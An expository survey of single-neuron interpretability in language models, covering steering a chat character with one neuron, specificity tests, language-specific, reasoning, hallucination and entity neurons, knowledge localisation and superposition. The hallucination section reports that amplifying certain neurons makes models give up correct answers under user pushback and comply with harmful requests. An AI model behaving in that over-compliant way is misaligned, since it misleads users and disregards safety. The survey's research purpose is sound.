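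Stronger amplification often doesn't work better. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours using directions instead of single neurons, and found that the expression of a trait rises and then falls as the steering gets stronger.

### A neuron that makes a character distant

In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) wanted to make a chat character called Sam more guarded using one of the 294,912 MLP neurons in Qwen3.5-4B. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, looked for neurons whose activations differed between the two, and chose neuron 7515 in layer 9. Their study combined a dose-response curve with random controls.

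Three language models rated how distant Sam's replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. They were not told which intervention had produced each reply. The dose is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of a typical residual stream vector.

| Intervention | Average distance, range over the three raters |
|---|---|
| None | 1.08–1.17 |
| Three random neurons in the same layer, +0.3 | 1.17–2.00 |
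| Neuron 7515, +0.3 | 2.58–2.96 |
| Neuron 7515, +0.4 | 3.08–3.29 |

As the dose rose from 0 to +0.4, the replies generally became more distant. At +0.5 they became vaguer but no more distant. Negative doses made little difference on average, probably because Sam was already eager.

At the same dose, the most effective of the three random neurons produced a rise roughly 40% to 50% as large as neuron 7515 did, so part of the effect comes from pushing the model hard in any direction. Neuron 7515's effect also followed changes of direction within a conversation, which is better evidence of control. Chawla and Dhiman planned 24 switches between warm and cool, and the raters judged that neuron 7515 moved the replies the right way in 18 to 21 of them, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron.

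The effect also depended on the prompt. On ordinary assistant tasks without the character, a dose of 0.3 lowered rated warmth only from 3.28 to 3.06. Even with the character, one distant "Sam" responded to news of a job with "OMG that's insane".

### Does producing something mean representing it?

A neuron that produces X when switched on does not necessarily represent X. Before finding neuron 7515, Chawla and Dhiman tried four neurons from an online catalogue that gives each one a label. The "Partner" neuron inserted words such as "partner" without making Sam behave like one. "Sleepy" made Sam talk about sleep. "Second Guesser" made the model repeat the prompt or drop the role, and "Secret obsession" produced repetitive nonsense. With the first two, someone who saw only a few striking samples could easily mistake a neuron that promotes certain words or a topic for one that controls a personality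 trait.

Neuron 7515 may also affect more than emotional distance. When asked for 9 times 6, the steered Sam sometimes replied "Who cares about math". At a steering strength of +0.3, Sam gave the answer in one of three trials, compared with all three without steering and eight of nine with random neurons. Three trials are very few, but the results suggest that the neuron may promote a general unwillingness to engage, of which emotional distance is one form.

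The inference can also fail because a neuron may respond to one thing and promote another, as the weather neuron responds to gloom and promotes the word "rain". To claim that a neuron represents X, a researcher needs evidence that X activates it in normal use and that activating it within its normal range produces X. The sentiment neuron comes fairly close, since its activation separates real positive reviews from negative ones and its two extremes push generated text toward opposite sentiments. The door units meet both conditions as a group, in places where a door is possible.

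The claim that channel 55 tracks the position of the cheese passes a harder test, because it predicts a different outcome for every position on the map. When researchers edit the channel to indicate a particular square, the agent often goes there. A general disturbance might make an agent wander or stop, but would be very unlikely to send it to one chosen square after another.

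## Whether an intervention changes only one behaviour

An intervention is specific if it changes only the target behaviour. Neuron 7515 made Sam more distant, but it may also have made Sam less willing to do arithmetic. Researchers can check only the behaviours they think to measure, so a claim of specificity depends on which behaviours they compared.

### Testing every set of neurons on every task

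The usual test starts with several tasks. For each task, researchers select the neurons that seem to matter most, ablate them, and measure performance on all the tasks. Suppose the losses for three tasks, in percentage points of accuracy, are:

| Neurons removed | Verb agreement | Addition | Recognising emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement neurons | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Addition neurons | 1 | 30 | 10 |
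| Emotion neurons | 1 | 2 | 12 |

Removing the emotion neurons costs the model 12 points on emotions and at most 2 on anything else. Removing the other neurons also costs it 9 or 10 points on emotions, because recognising emotions is easy to disrupt. To show convincingly that neurons are specific to a task, researchers need to show that removing them harms that task more than other tasks, and also more than removing other neurons does.

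Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, built a score from the second comparison. They asked four models that accept speech to name the emotion in recordings in 12 languages. For each emotion, they selected the 0.5% of neurons that fired on it most distinctively. The score for emotion $e$ is

$$\text{specificity}(e) = \Delta_{e}(\text{own neurons}) - \Delta_{e}(\text{other emotions' neurons}),$$

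where $\Delta_e$ is the change in accuracy on $e$, and the second term is an average over the other emotions. In the toy table, agreement scores −20 − (−1) = −19, and emotions score −12 − (−9.5) = −2.5.

When Zhao and colleagues combined evidence from eight languages to choose the neurons, silencing them gave average scores from −7.1 to −17.6 in the four models, and multiplying their activations by 1.5 gave scores from +3.5 to +7.0. On average, therefore, an emotion's own neurons affect it more than other emotions' neurons do. But a score of −10 could mean that silencing an emotion's own neurons lowers performance on it by 10 points while silencing another emotion's neurons lowers it by 0, or that the losses are 30 and 20. The score also covers only five emotion categories, so it doesn't measure whether silencing the "anger" neurons affects other abilities, such as transcribing speech.

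### Why overlap is weaker evidence

Counting how many neurons two sets share takes less compute than running ablations. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the size of the sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. A low index does not prove that the mechanisms are separate, because different neurons can perform the same function.

When Zhao and colleagues selected emotion neurons separately for each of eight languages, the index for a pair of languages was mostly below 0.10. Yet silencing the neurons they found using English speech also had an effect in other languages. In Kimi-Audio, it gave an average score of −13.0 across the eight languages and −12.8 across four languages not used in the selection.

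Overlap between neurons can also be misleading evidence of what causes a behaviour. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one of 15 languages before introducing English. Using ablations, they traced the first language's influence to attention units in the late layers, not to MLP neurons, even though the overlap between the models' English grammar neurons depended on the distance between the languages.

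### Neurons for one language

Some neurons fire mostly on text in one or two languages. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a score for finding them, called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each language $k$, researchers measure the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They divide these shares by their total to get $p'_k$, and compute

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k.$$

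A low score means that the neuron fires mostly in a few languages. Suppose the languages are French, Thai and Russian. A neuron that fires on 20% of tokens in all three scores 1.10, the maximum. One that fires on 30% of French tokens and 3% of tokens in each of the other two scores 0.57. One that fires equally often on French and Thai but never on Russian scores 0.69. With 18 languages the maximum is 2.89, so 0.69 would be low. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons shared between languages in this way still count as specific.

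Researchers typically discard neurons that seldom fire in any language and keep the 1% with the lowest scores. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tries cut-offs of up to 5%. In Qwen3-8B, 1% would be more than 4,000 neurons. A fixed percentage always produces some "language-specific" neurons, so the label needs a causal test.

The score also depends on which languages are compared. A neuron for Romance languages will look specific to French if French is the only Romance language tested. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) avoids this with a frequency score, which counts how often a neuron's activation in one language exceeds a high percentile of its overall activations.

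*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tested the effect of neurons selected with LAPE on the language of a model's answers. For a question in language $k$, the researchers compared the probabilities of the same answer in language $k$ and in a target language $l$:

$$\delta = \log p(\text{answer in } l) - \log p(\text{answer in } k)$$

The Language Steering Shift is the share of questions on which $\delta$ rises after the intervention. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on Indonesian questions. "High" is the neuron's highest average activation on any sentence in the target language, and "low" is the 10th percentile of its activations in the test sentence.

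| Target language | Its neurons set high | Set to zero | Set low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 100% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Thai | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| French | 100% | 84.9% | 7.6% |
| English | 99.5% | 84.3% | 33.5% |
| Malay | 47.6% | 37.8% | 38.9% |

Setting the neurons high shifted the probabilities towards nearly every target language. Malay, which closely resembles Indonesian, was an exception. Even a tiny rise in $\delta$ counts towards the score, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that the model answered in Russian.

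Setting the Russian and Thai neurons to zero made those languages less likely, as expected, but setting the French neurons to zero usually made French more likely. This may be because an idle neuron's activation is often slightly negative, so zero can be an increase. Setting the French neurons to a low value avoids this problem, and doing so moved the model away from French.

These neurons may also respond partly to writing systems. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues in its title that script matters more than structure. The amplification study found overlapping neurons for Chinese and Japanese, which share characters but are not closely related.

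The effects on accuracy show how specific the amplification is. The researchers set each language's neurons high while six models answered questions in that language or in others. The ranges below are the models' average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | Same language | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Include-lite) | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| Resolving pronouns (XWinograd) | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
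| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

On the two reasoning tests, amplifying a language's neurons hardly helped in that language and clearly harmed performance in others. A translation test suggests why. When prompted to translate English into French, SeaLLMs-v3-7B scored 30.5 on BLEU (a 0 to 100 measure of how closely a translation matches a reference), and amplifying the French neurons lowered the score by 1.4. When the prompt referred only to "the target language", the model scored 0.3, and amplification raised the score to 25.0. So amplifying the neurons affected which language the model wrote in but did not improve its ability to translate.

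### Neurons for a kind of reasoning

The largest test of this kind is the modularity study by Han and colleagues, who swapped in activations from near-copies of each problem, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15. They used 46 tasks in four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and scored each neuron by

$$\text{attribution} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z},$$

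where $z$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the logits of the two problems' answers. This estimates the effect of patching the neuron without running a separate experiment for each one. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

The researchers then tested each source task's neurons on every other task. While the model solved a target problem, they set those neurons to their values on the near-copy of that problem. If the neurons for verb agreement also carried information needed for addition, the model's answer to 86 + 15 should move towards 102. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

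| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, this domain's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Over all pairs of tasks, the loss averaged 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The within-domain figure mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the within-domain average is 19.1 points. Social reasoning showed the same pattern as the other domains, but neither of its comparisons was statistically significant.

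Much of the damage also comes from the misleading replacement values. In Qwen2.5-32B, these values lowered scores within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 when Han and colleagues used each neuron's mean and 6.2 when they used zero. The contrast between domains persisted despite these differences.

The results support specificity to broad domains but not to individual tasks. Removing neurons selected for one language task also harms performance on other language tasks, and some tasks within a domain are very similar, such as addition in digits and addition in words. The effect also becomes less specific as more neurons are removed. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing the top 0.05% of neurons lowered scores by 15.0 points within a domain and about 1 point across domains. Removing the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points.

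The study also illustrates how overlap alone can overstate the connection between domains. The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much as chance would predict. Yet ablating one domain's neurons does little harm to the others.

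Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, and found a division between language and reasoning but not between the three kinds of reasoning. The finer divisions therefore seem to depend on a model's ability to do the tasks. This is evidence against the explanation that tasks in one domain group together because they share vocabulary.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

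A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They trained a classifier on how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output during the answer, with a penalty that pushes the classifier's weights for most neurons to zero.

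The neurons left with positive weights, called H-neurons, made up less than 0.1% of each model's neurons, and Gemma-3-4B had about 35 of them. Classifiers using these neurons in six models identified false answers to new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

Amplifying the H-neurons changed several behaviours. As Gao and colleagues raised the activations from zero to three times their normal level, models generally became more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), trust misleading context, give up correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it.

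This broader description has some support, because it predicted results on tests that the researchers had not used to find the neurons. But all four tests measured compliance, so they can't show that unrelated behaviours stayed the same. Gao and colleagues favoured sets of neurons whose suppression preserved accuracy on trivia. They still found that simply suppressing or amplifying neurons was not enough to control the model's behaviour, and named preserving the model's usefulness as a central difficulty.

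Later studies found much weaker effects on factual accuracy. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) set the H-neurons to zero in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by a statistically insignificant 0.2 percentage points. They also trained detectors in six subjects. A detector scored a wrong answer higher than a right one 78.3% of the time in its own subject but only 56.3% of the time in another, compared with 50% for guessing. This poor transfer may partly reflect the choice of subjects, which included spotting vulnerable code and labelling the sentiment of financial news, where many wrong answers are ordinary misclassifications.

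In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that setting nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B to zero lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant drop. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce the effect. But if the nine neurons caused false answers, zeroing them should have raised accuracy. Cavus and colleagues did not test the model's general abilities, so they could not rule out that the intervention had damaged the model more broadly.

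Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with a neuron that was not selected. When several neurons carry similar information, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the choice can be arbitrary. The neurons selected for biomedical questions and for general web questions did not overlap, yet the detector trained on web questions ranked a false biomedical answer above a true one 81% of the time.

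### From sets to single neurons

Most of these results concern sets of tens to thousands of neurons, and a set can be specific even if none of its members is. Suppose each of 100 neurons adds 0.05 to a model's margin on verb agreement and 0.05 to its margin on one other task, a different one for each neuron. If the effects are additive, removing all 100 neurons lowers the margin on agreement by 5 and the margin on each of the other tasks by 0.05. The set is highly specific to agreement, but each neuron matters equally to two tasks. A specific set could also contain a few highly specific neurons and many that do almost nothing.

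The modularity study therefore doesn't show that a model contains a neuron for physics, nor does the amplification study show that one exists for French. To make such a claim, researchers have to intervene on the neuron by itself and measure many behaviours, as Zhou and colleagues did when they removed a bed unit and checked every class of scene. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B is one candidate for such a test. Cavus and colleagues' method selected it for both trivia and biomedical questions, and again in a medical version of the model, but they did not ablate it alone.

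## Whether facts depend on a few neurons

A language model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" must have that fact somewhere in its weights. Localisation is the attempt to trace a fact to a small part of the network, sometimes a handful of neurons. Saying that a fact "is in" certain neurons can mean one of three things: that the weights of those neurons contain the fact (storage), that the model goes through those neurons to reach information in other weights (access), or only that changing the neurons changes the answer (control).

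In a toy model, neuron P fires on the name "Barack Obama" and writes a vector that identifies him. In a later layer, neuron Q reads this vector along with a question about a spouse and promotes "Michelle", while neuron R reads it along with a question about a birthplace and promotes "Hawaii". Silencing P removes both answers, even though Q and R store the facts and P only gives access to them. Another neuron, S, fires on every question about a spouse but has little effect on the answer. If a researcher rewrote S's output vector to strongly promote "Angela", the model would name the wrong wife. The researcher could therefore control the answer through S, even though S contributed little to the original one.

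### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading an MLP layer as a memory. In the older design, where each neuron has one input weight vector, the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

The "key" $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s input weight vector, the "value" $v_i$ is its output vector, and $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is its activation.

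Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 passages that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. A neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to passages about television shows. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's output vector promoted most matched the next word of its top passage for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with about 0.0004% expected by chance.

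These memories usually act in combination. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it. Describing neurons as memories therefore does not imply that each fact is stored in its own neuron.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such entries in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. They scored each neuron on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" by

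$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is $w$. For each prompt, they kept neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the best one. They then kept only the neurons that recurred across most rewordings of the same fact, to filter out neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words.

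This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. That average is weak evidence about BERT, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average lay between 2 and 5. The overlaps are more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared only 0.09.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. A fall of 29% would take a probability of 0.80 to 0.57, which still leaves the correct answer the most likely. The zeroing result also follows partly from the method, because when only one neuron changes, the integral above equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the loss from zeroing that neuron.

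A more independent test used new sentences from web searches. When the sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 with the answer masked. It was 0.019 on sentences found by searching for the first part alone.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the output vectors of a fact's neurons and adding eight times the embedding of a new answer. The model then gave the new answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 0% when they edited random neurons. This shows that editing these neurons can change the answer, but not that the old answer came from them, because a neuron that fires on the question will promote whatever someone writes into its output vector.

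### Knowledge or word patterns?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues ran the same search on a choice that involves no factual knowledge: "this" or "that" versus "these" or "those". They found two neurons in BERT, one for singular and one for plural. Silencing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with words such as "several" that the search had not used. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often goes with a plural. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

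Silencing these neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on model and dataset.

They also tested ROME, a method that changes a fact by rewriting the weights of an MLP layer. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but its output still gave Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit, its output recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that MLP weights contain "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

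The edits show that being able to change a model's output on one sentence is a poor guide to where the model stores a fact, but the wider conclusion depends on what counts as knowledge. A model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, so that changing one would not change the other. Failing the symmetry test would then show that the model's knowledge is fragmented, not that it has none. Finding grammar and facts by the same method isn't evidence against storage either, since the same kind of weights could contain both.

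Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, kept the neurons but gave up the idea that each fact has a fixed set of them. They searched for neurons separately for each rewording of a fact and computed

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one rewording}}{\text{neurons found for any rewording}}.$$

If three rewordings of a fact lead to the neuron sets {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G, H}, only A recurs among the eight neurons, so the consistency score is 1/8, or 0.125. In LLaMA3-8B, three search methods all classed 77% of facts as inconsistent, with average scores of about 0.03. That share depends on the cut-off, but even the facts classed as consistent averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

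Chen and colleagues erased the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording of an inconsistent fact. The effect hardly carried over to other wordings, scoring 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues propose that such neurons are specific to the wording of the question, and that attention selects among them.

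Some high-scoring neurons may be unrelated to the fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to a group of 27 general-purpose "routing" neurons, and the same routing neurons recurred across unrelated facts. The overlap arises partly because the method selects influential neurons, and routing neurons influence many predictions.

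### Entity cells

Each knowledge neuron is supposed to be specific to one fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked instead for neurons specific to one person, place or work, whatever the question about it. They call these neurons entity cells, after the grandmother cell.

They took 200 popular entities and seven models, and ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name they recorded the activation $a$ of every MLP neuron and standardised it,

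$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 general prompts and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The stability score is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the prompts about that entity. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model is the candidate entity cell.

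A neuron with $z$ values of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. One with values of 20 and 2 has the same mean but scores about 13. The score is therefore high for neurons that respond strongly whatever the prompt asks. But Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can also score highly by coincidence. One with values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores about 1,800. Among the more than half a million neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, a few will have values this close by chance, so a candidate needs a causal test.

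In that model, 99% of the top candidates were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. This fits the idea that early layers identify who or what a name refers to. The score may exaggerate the pattern, since activations in early layers depend less on the rest of the prompt and so vary less between prompts.

To test whether recall depends on a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. They scored recall on a scale where 1 matches the intact model and 0 matches recall for an unfamiliar name. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama cell (neuron 10941 in layer 2) by −3 cut recall of facts about Obama to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a similar test, which required recall of the entity to fall substantially without the model breaking down.

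This is strong evidence that the neuron has selective control, but weaker evidence that it is necessary. Multiplying by −3 makes the neuron push away from Obama three times as hard as it normally pushes towards him. Suppose the model's signal for Obama has a strength of 6 and the neuron supplies 2 of it. Setting the neuron to zero leaves 4, which may be enough. Multiplying it by −3 leaves 4 − 6 = −2, so a neuron that supplies only a third of the signal can make the total negative.

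The reverse experiment replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". Yona and colleagues set the model's internal state at X to an average over many entities, then set the cell's activation to

$$m + \alpha(v - m),$$

where $m$ is its value in that average state and $v$ is its value for the real entity. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On the 109 questions that the model got right by this standard when it saw the name, the right cell succeeded 63.3% of the time. The average state alone succeeded 1.8% of the time, and so did a cell belonging to another entity. One cell was usually enough: 41 of 79 entities passed with a single cell and 42 with up to five.

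The contrast with another entity's cell shows that the effect is specific. But Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine values of $\alpha$, from 1 to 200, for each entity, and acknowledge that this makes the result optimistic. At 200, the intervention moves the cell 200 times as far from its average value as the real name would. The average state also already contains the information that X is some well-known entity, so the cell only has to determine which one.

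The top cell usually stayed the same across misspellings of Obama's name, between "FBI" and its full form, and across several scripts for Paris. These cells are therefore hard to explain as detectors of one string of letters. But different entities sometimes share a top cell, as Madrid does with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at that word. Mexico and New Mexico have different top cells, however, so the last word alone doesn't determine which cell ranks first.

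Ordinary further training rarely changes an entity's top neuron. After Qwen2.5-7B's developers trained it to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same one. The results are much weaker in other model families. In the table, a neuron passes the injection test if it restores at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly beats the controls, with up to five neurons allowed per entity.

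| Model | Entities that pass suppression, out of 200 | Of those, pass injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing an entity's cell also harmed recall of the control entity. Even within the Qwen family, the causal effects were weaker in Qwen3-8B. All 200 entities are popular, so the results provide little evidence about obscure people, for whom a model may have no dedicated neuron.

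### Facts spread over many neurons

In the series *Fact Finding* (2023), a team at Google DeepMind tried to work out neuron by neuron how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. They first reduced the process to three stages. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the name at its last token. The MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a representation of the athlete. Finally, attention heads in later layers extract the sport from that representation. A version of the model with only these parts was correct about 85% of the time.

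The middle stage was hard to explain. If a neuron simply added up evidence from the first name and the surname, and it responded to the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it would also have to respond to at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because those two names contain the same four parts. A neuron can avoid this by firing only when both halves of a name are present. The team tested whether individual neurons recognise whole names in this way and each output all the facts the model has stored about the athlete.

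Several results counted against the idea. The MLP layers depended on one another's output, so the neurons were not all working in parallel from the raw name. For the neurons that most directly affected the predicted sport, the team measured how much the response to a full name exceeded the sum of the responses to each half. In the median case, only about 23% of this extra response arose in the neuron itself, and earlier layers had computed the rest.

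The most direct test used nine facts about Michael Jordan. Researchers replaced the activation of each neuron in MLP layers 2 to 6 with its mean, one neuron at a time, and recorded the effect on each fact. If the same neurons supplied all nine facts, the effects would be strongly correlated across facts. The correlations were very low, except between the year the NBA drafted Jordan and the year of an Olympic appearance.

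Some single neurons did affect the model's answers. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 tended to fire more on baseball players than on other athletes. Replacing its activation with its mean raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. This neuron helps supply one attribute for many people, unlike an entity cell, which is supposed to identify one person across many questions. Neuron 6045 also fired on unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links".

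Spreading facts over all of a layer's neurons can be efficient. Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, built an MLP layer that stores facts without any training. Its neurons have random input weights. If $\phi_j(k_i)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on the subject of fact $i$, and $u_i$ is the vector for that fact's answer, the neuron's output vector is

$$w_j = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \phi_j(k_i)\,u_i.$$

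In this construction, every neuron holds a small part of all $F$ facts. When the network receives a known subject, the parts that belong to its answer add up, while the others largely cancel. The number of weights required grows in proportion to $F \log F$, the slowest growth that information theory allows. A separate gated neuron for each fact would require 12,288 weights per fact in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers. The construction proves that a network can store facts without any fact-specific neurons, but Garcia and colleagues leave open whether trained language models do so.

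### Whether the findings conflict

One neuron could identify a person while many others supply the person's attributes, as P does for Q and R in the toy model. The entity cells fit this reading, since a single cell affects answers to different questions about the same entity. But injection alone can't establish it, because the cell's output vector might already contain the spouse, the birthplace and everything else. The cell would then store the facts as well as give access to them.

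Evidence about whole layers favours the view that an early neuron helps the model access facts rather than storing them. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed the model's representation of the name through only some of the layers, and gave the skipped layers activations from a prompt about someone else. For most facts, the representation had to pass through more than one layer before the model could answer, but many of the layers in between could be skipped. If this also holds in Qwen2.5-7B, one early neuron is unlikely to supply the complete answers by itself.

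Hochman and colleagues also found that most facts had at least one alternative route through later layers. An entity cell could therefore be the usual route to a fact without being the only one. This may also explain why edits can succeed in layers that don't store the fact, since an edit only needs to change a step on the model's usual route.

The Michael Jordan test is harder to reconcile with entity cells. If one neuron in layers 2 to 6 of Pythia identified Jordan, replacing it should have damaged all nine facts. The neuron might be in layer 0 or 1, where Qwen2.5-7B has its cells for Trump and Paris, or backups might have hidden its effect. Or Pythia might have no such neuron, which would fit the weak results outside the Qwen family. The Pythia study also used mean ablation, which is a milder intervention than multiplying by −3. Mean-ablating the 131 cells in Qwen2.5-7B and measuring several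 facts for each entity would show how much of the model's normal recall passes through those cells.

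## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. This neuron, called 4e:55 after its layer and its number within that layer, became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *What are polysemantic neurons?*, an introduction to the subject, gives the older reading that the neuron does not track any property cats and cars share, such as sleekness.

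Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, a single weight sets the strength of all 25 possible connections between those things. A researcher who finds a large weight can't tell which of the 25 connections the network uses.

### The argument against reading neurons

Many researchers concluded that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Their argument runs as follows:

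1. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons.
2. So unrelated concepts have to share neurons.
3. So the activation of one neuron has no single meaning.
4. So researchers need another unit, such as the learned features of a sparse autoencoder.

Testing whether a network represents more concepts than it has neurons is hard because there is no agreed way to count concepts. Even if a network does, unrelated concepts don't have to share neurons. For example, ten neurons for colours and ten for objects can represent 100 kinds of coloured object, such as red cars and blue chairs, while each neuron still has one clear meaning.

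A polysemantic neuron is also not proof that a network has run out of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways such neurons can arise. In the simplest, the network has enough neurons for all its concepts but does not give each concept its own neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts. "Cat" sets the neurons to (0.71, 0.71) and "car" to (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two patterns are at right angles, so a later layer can read each concept perfectly, even when both are present.

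### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition is the explanation that applies when there really are too many concepts. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in 2022, using small networks that they trained on artificial data. The simplest case has three concepts and two neurons. Two neurons can hold only two patterns at right angles, so the best the network can do is to spread the three patterns evenly, 120 degrees apart:

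$$d_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0), \quad d_{\text{car}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_{\text{piano}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

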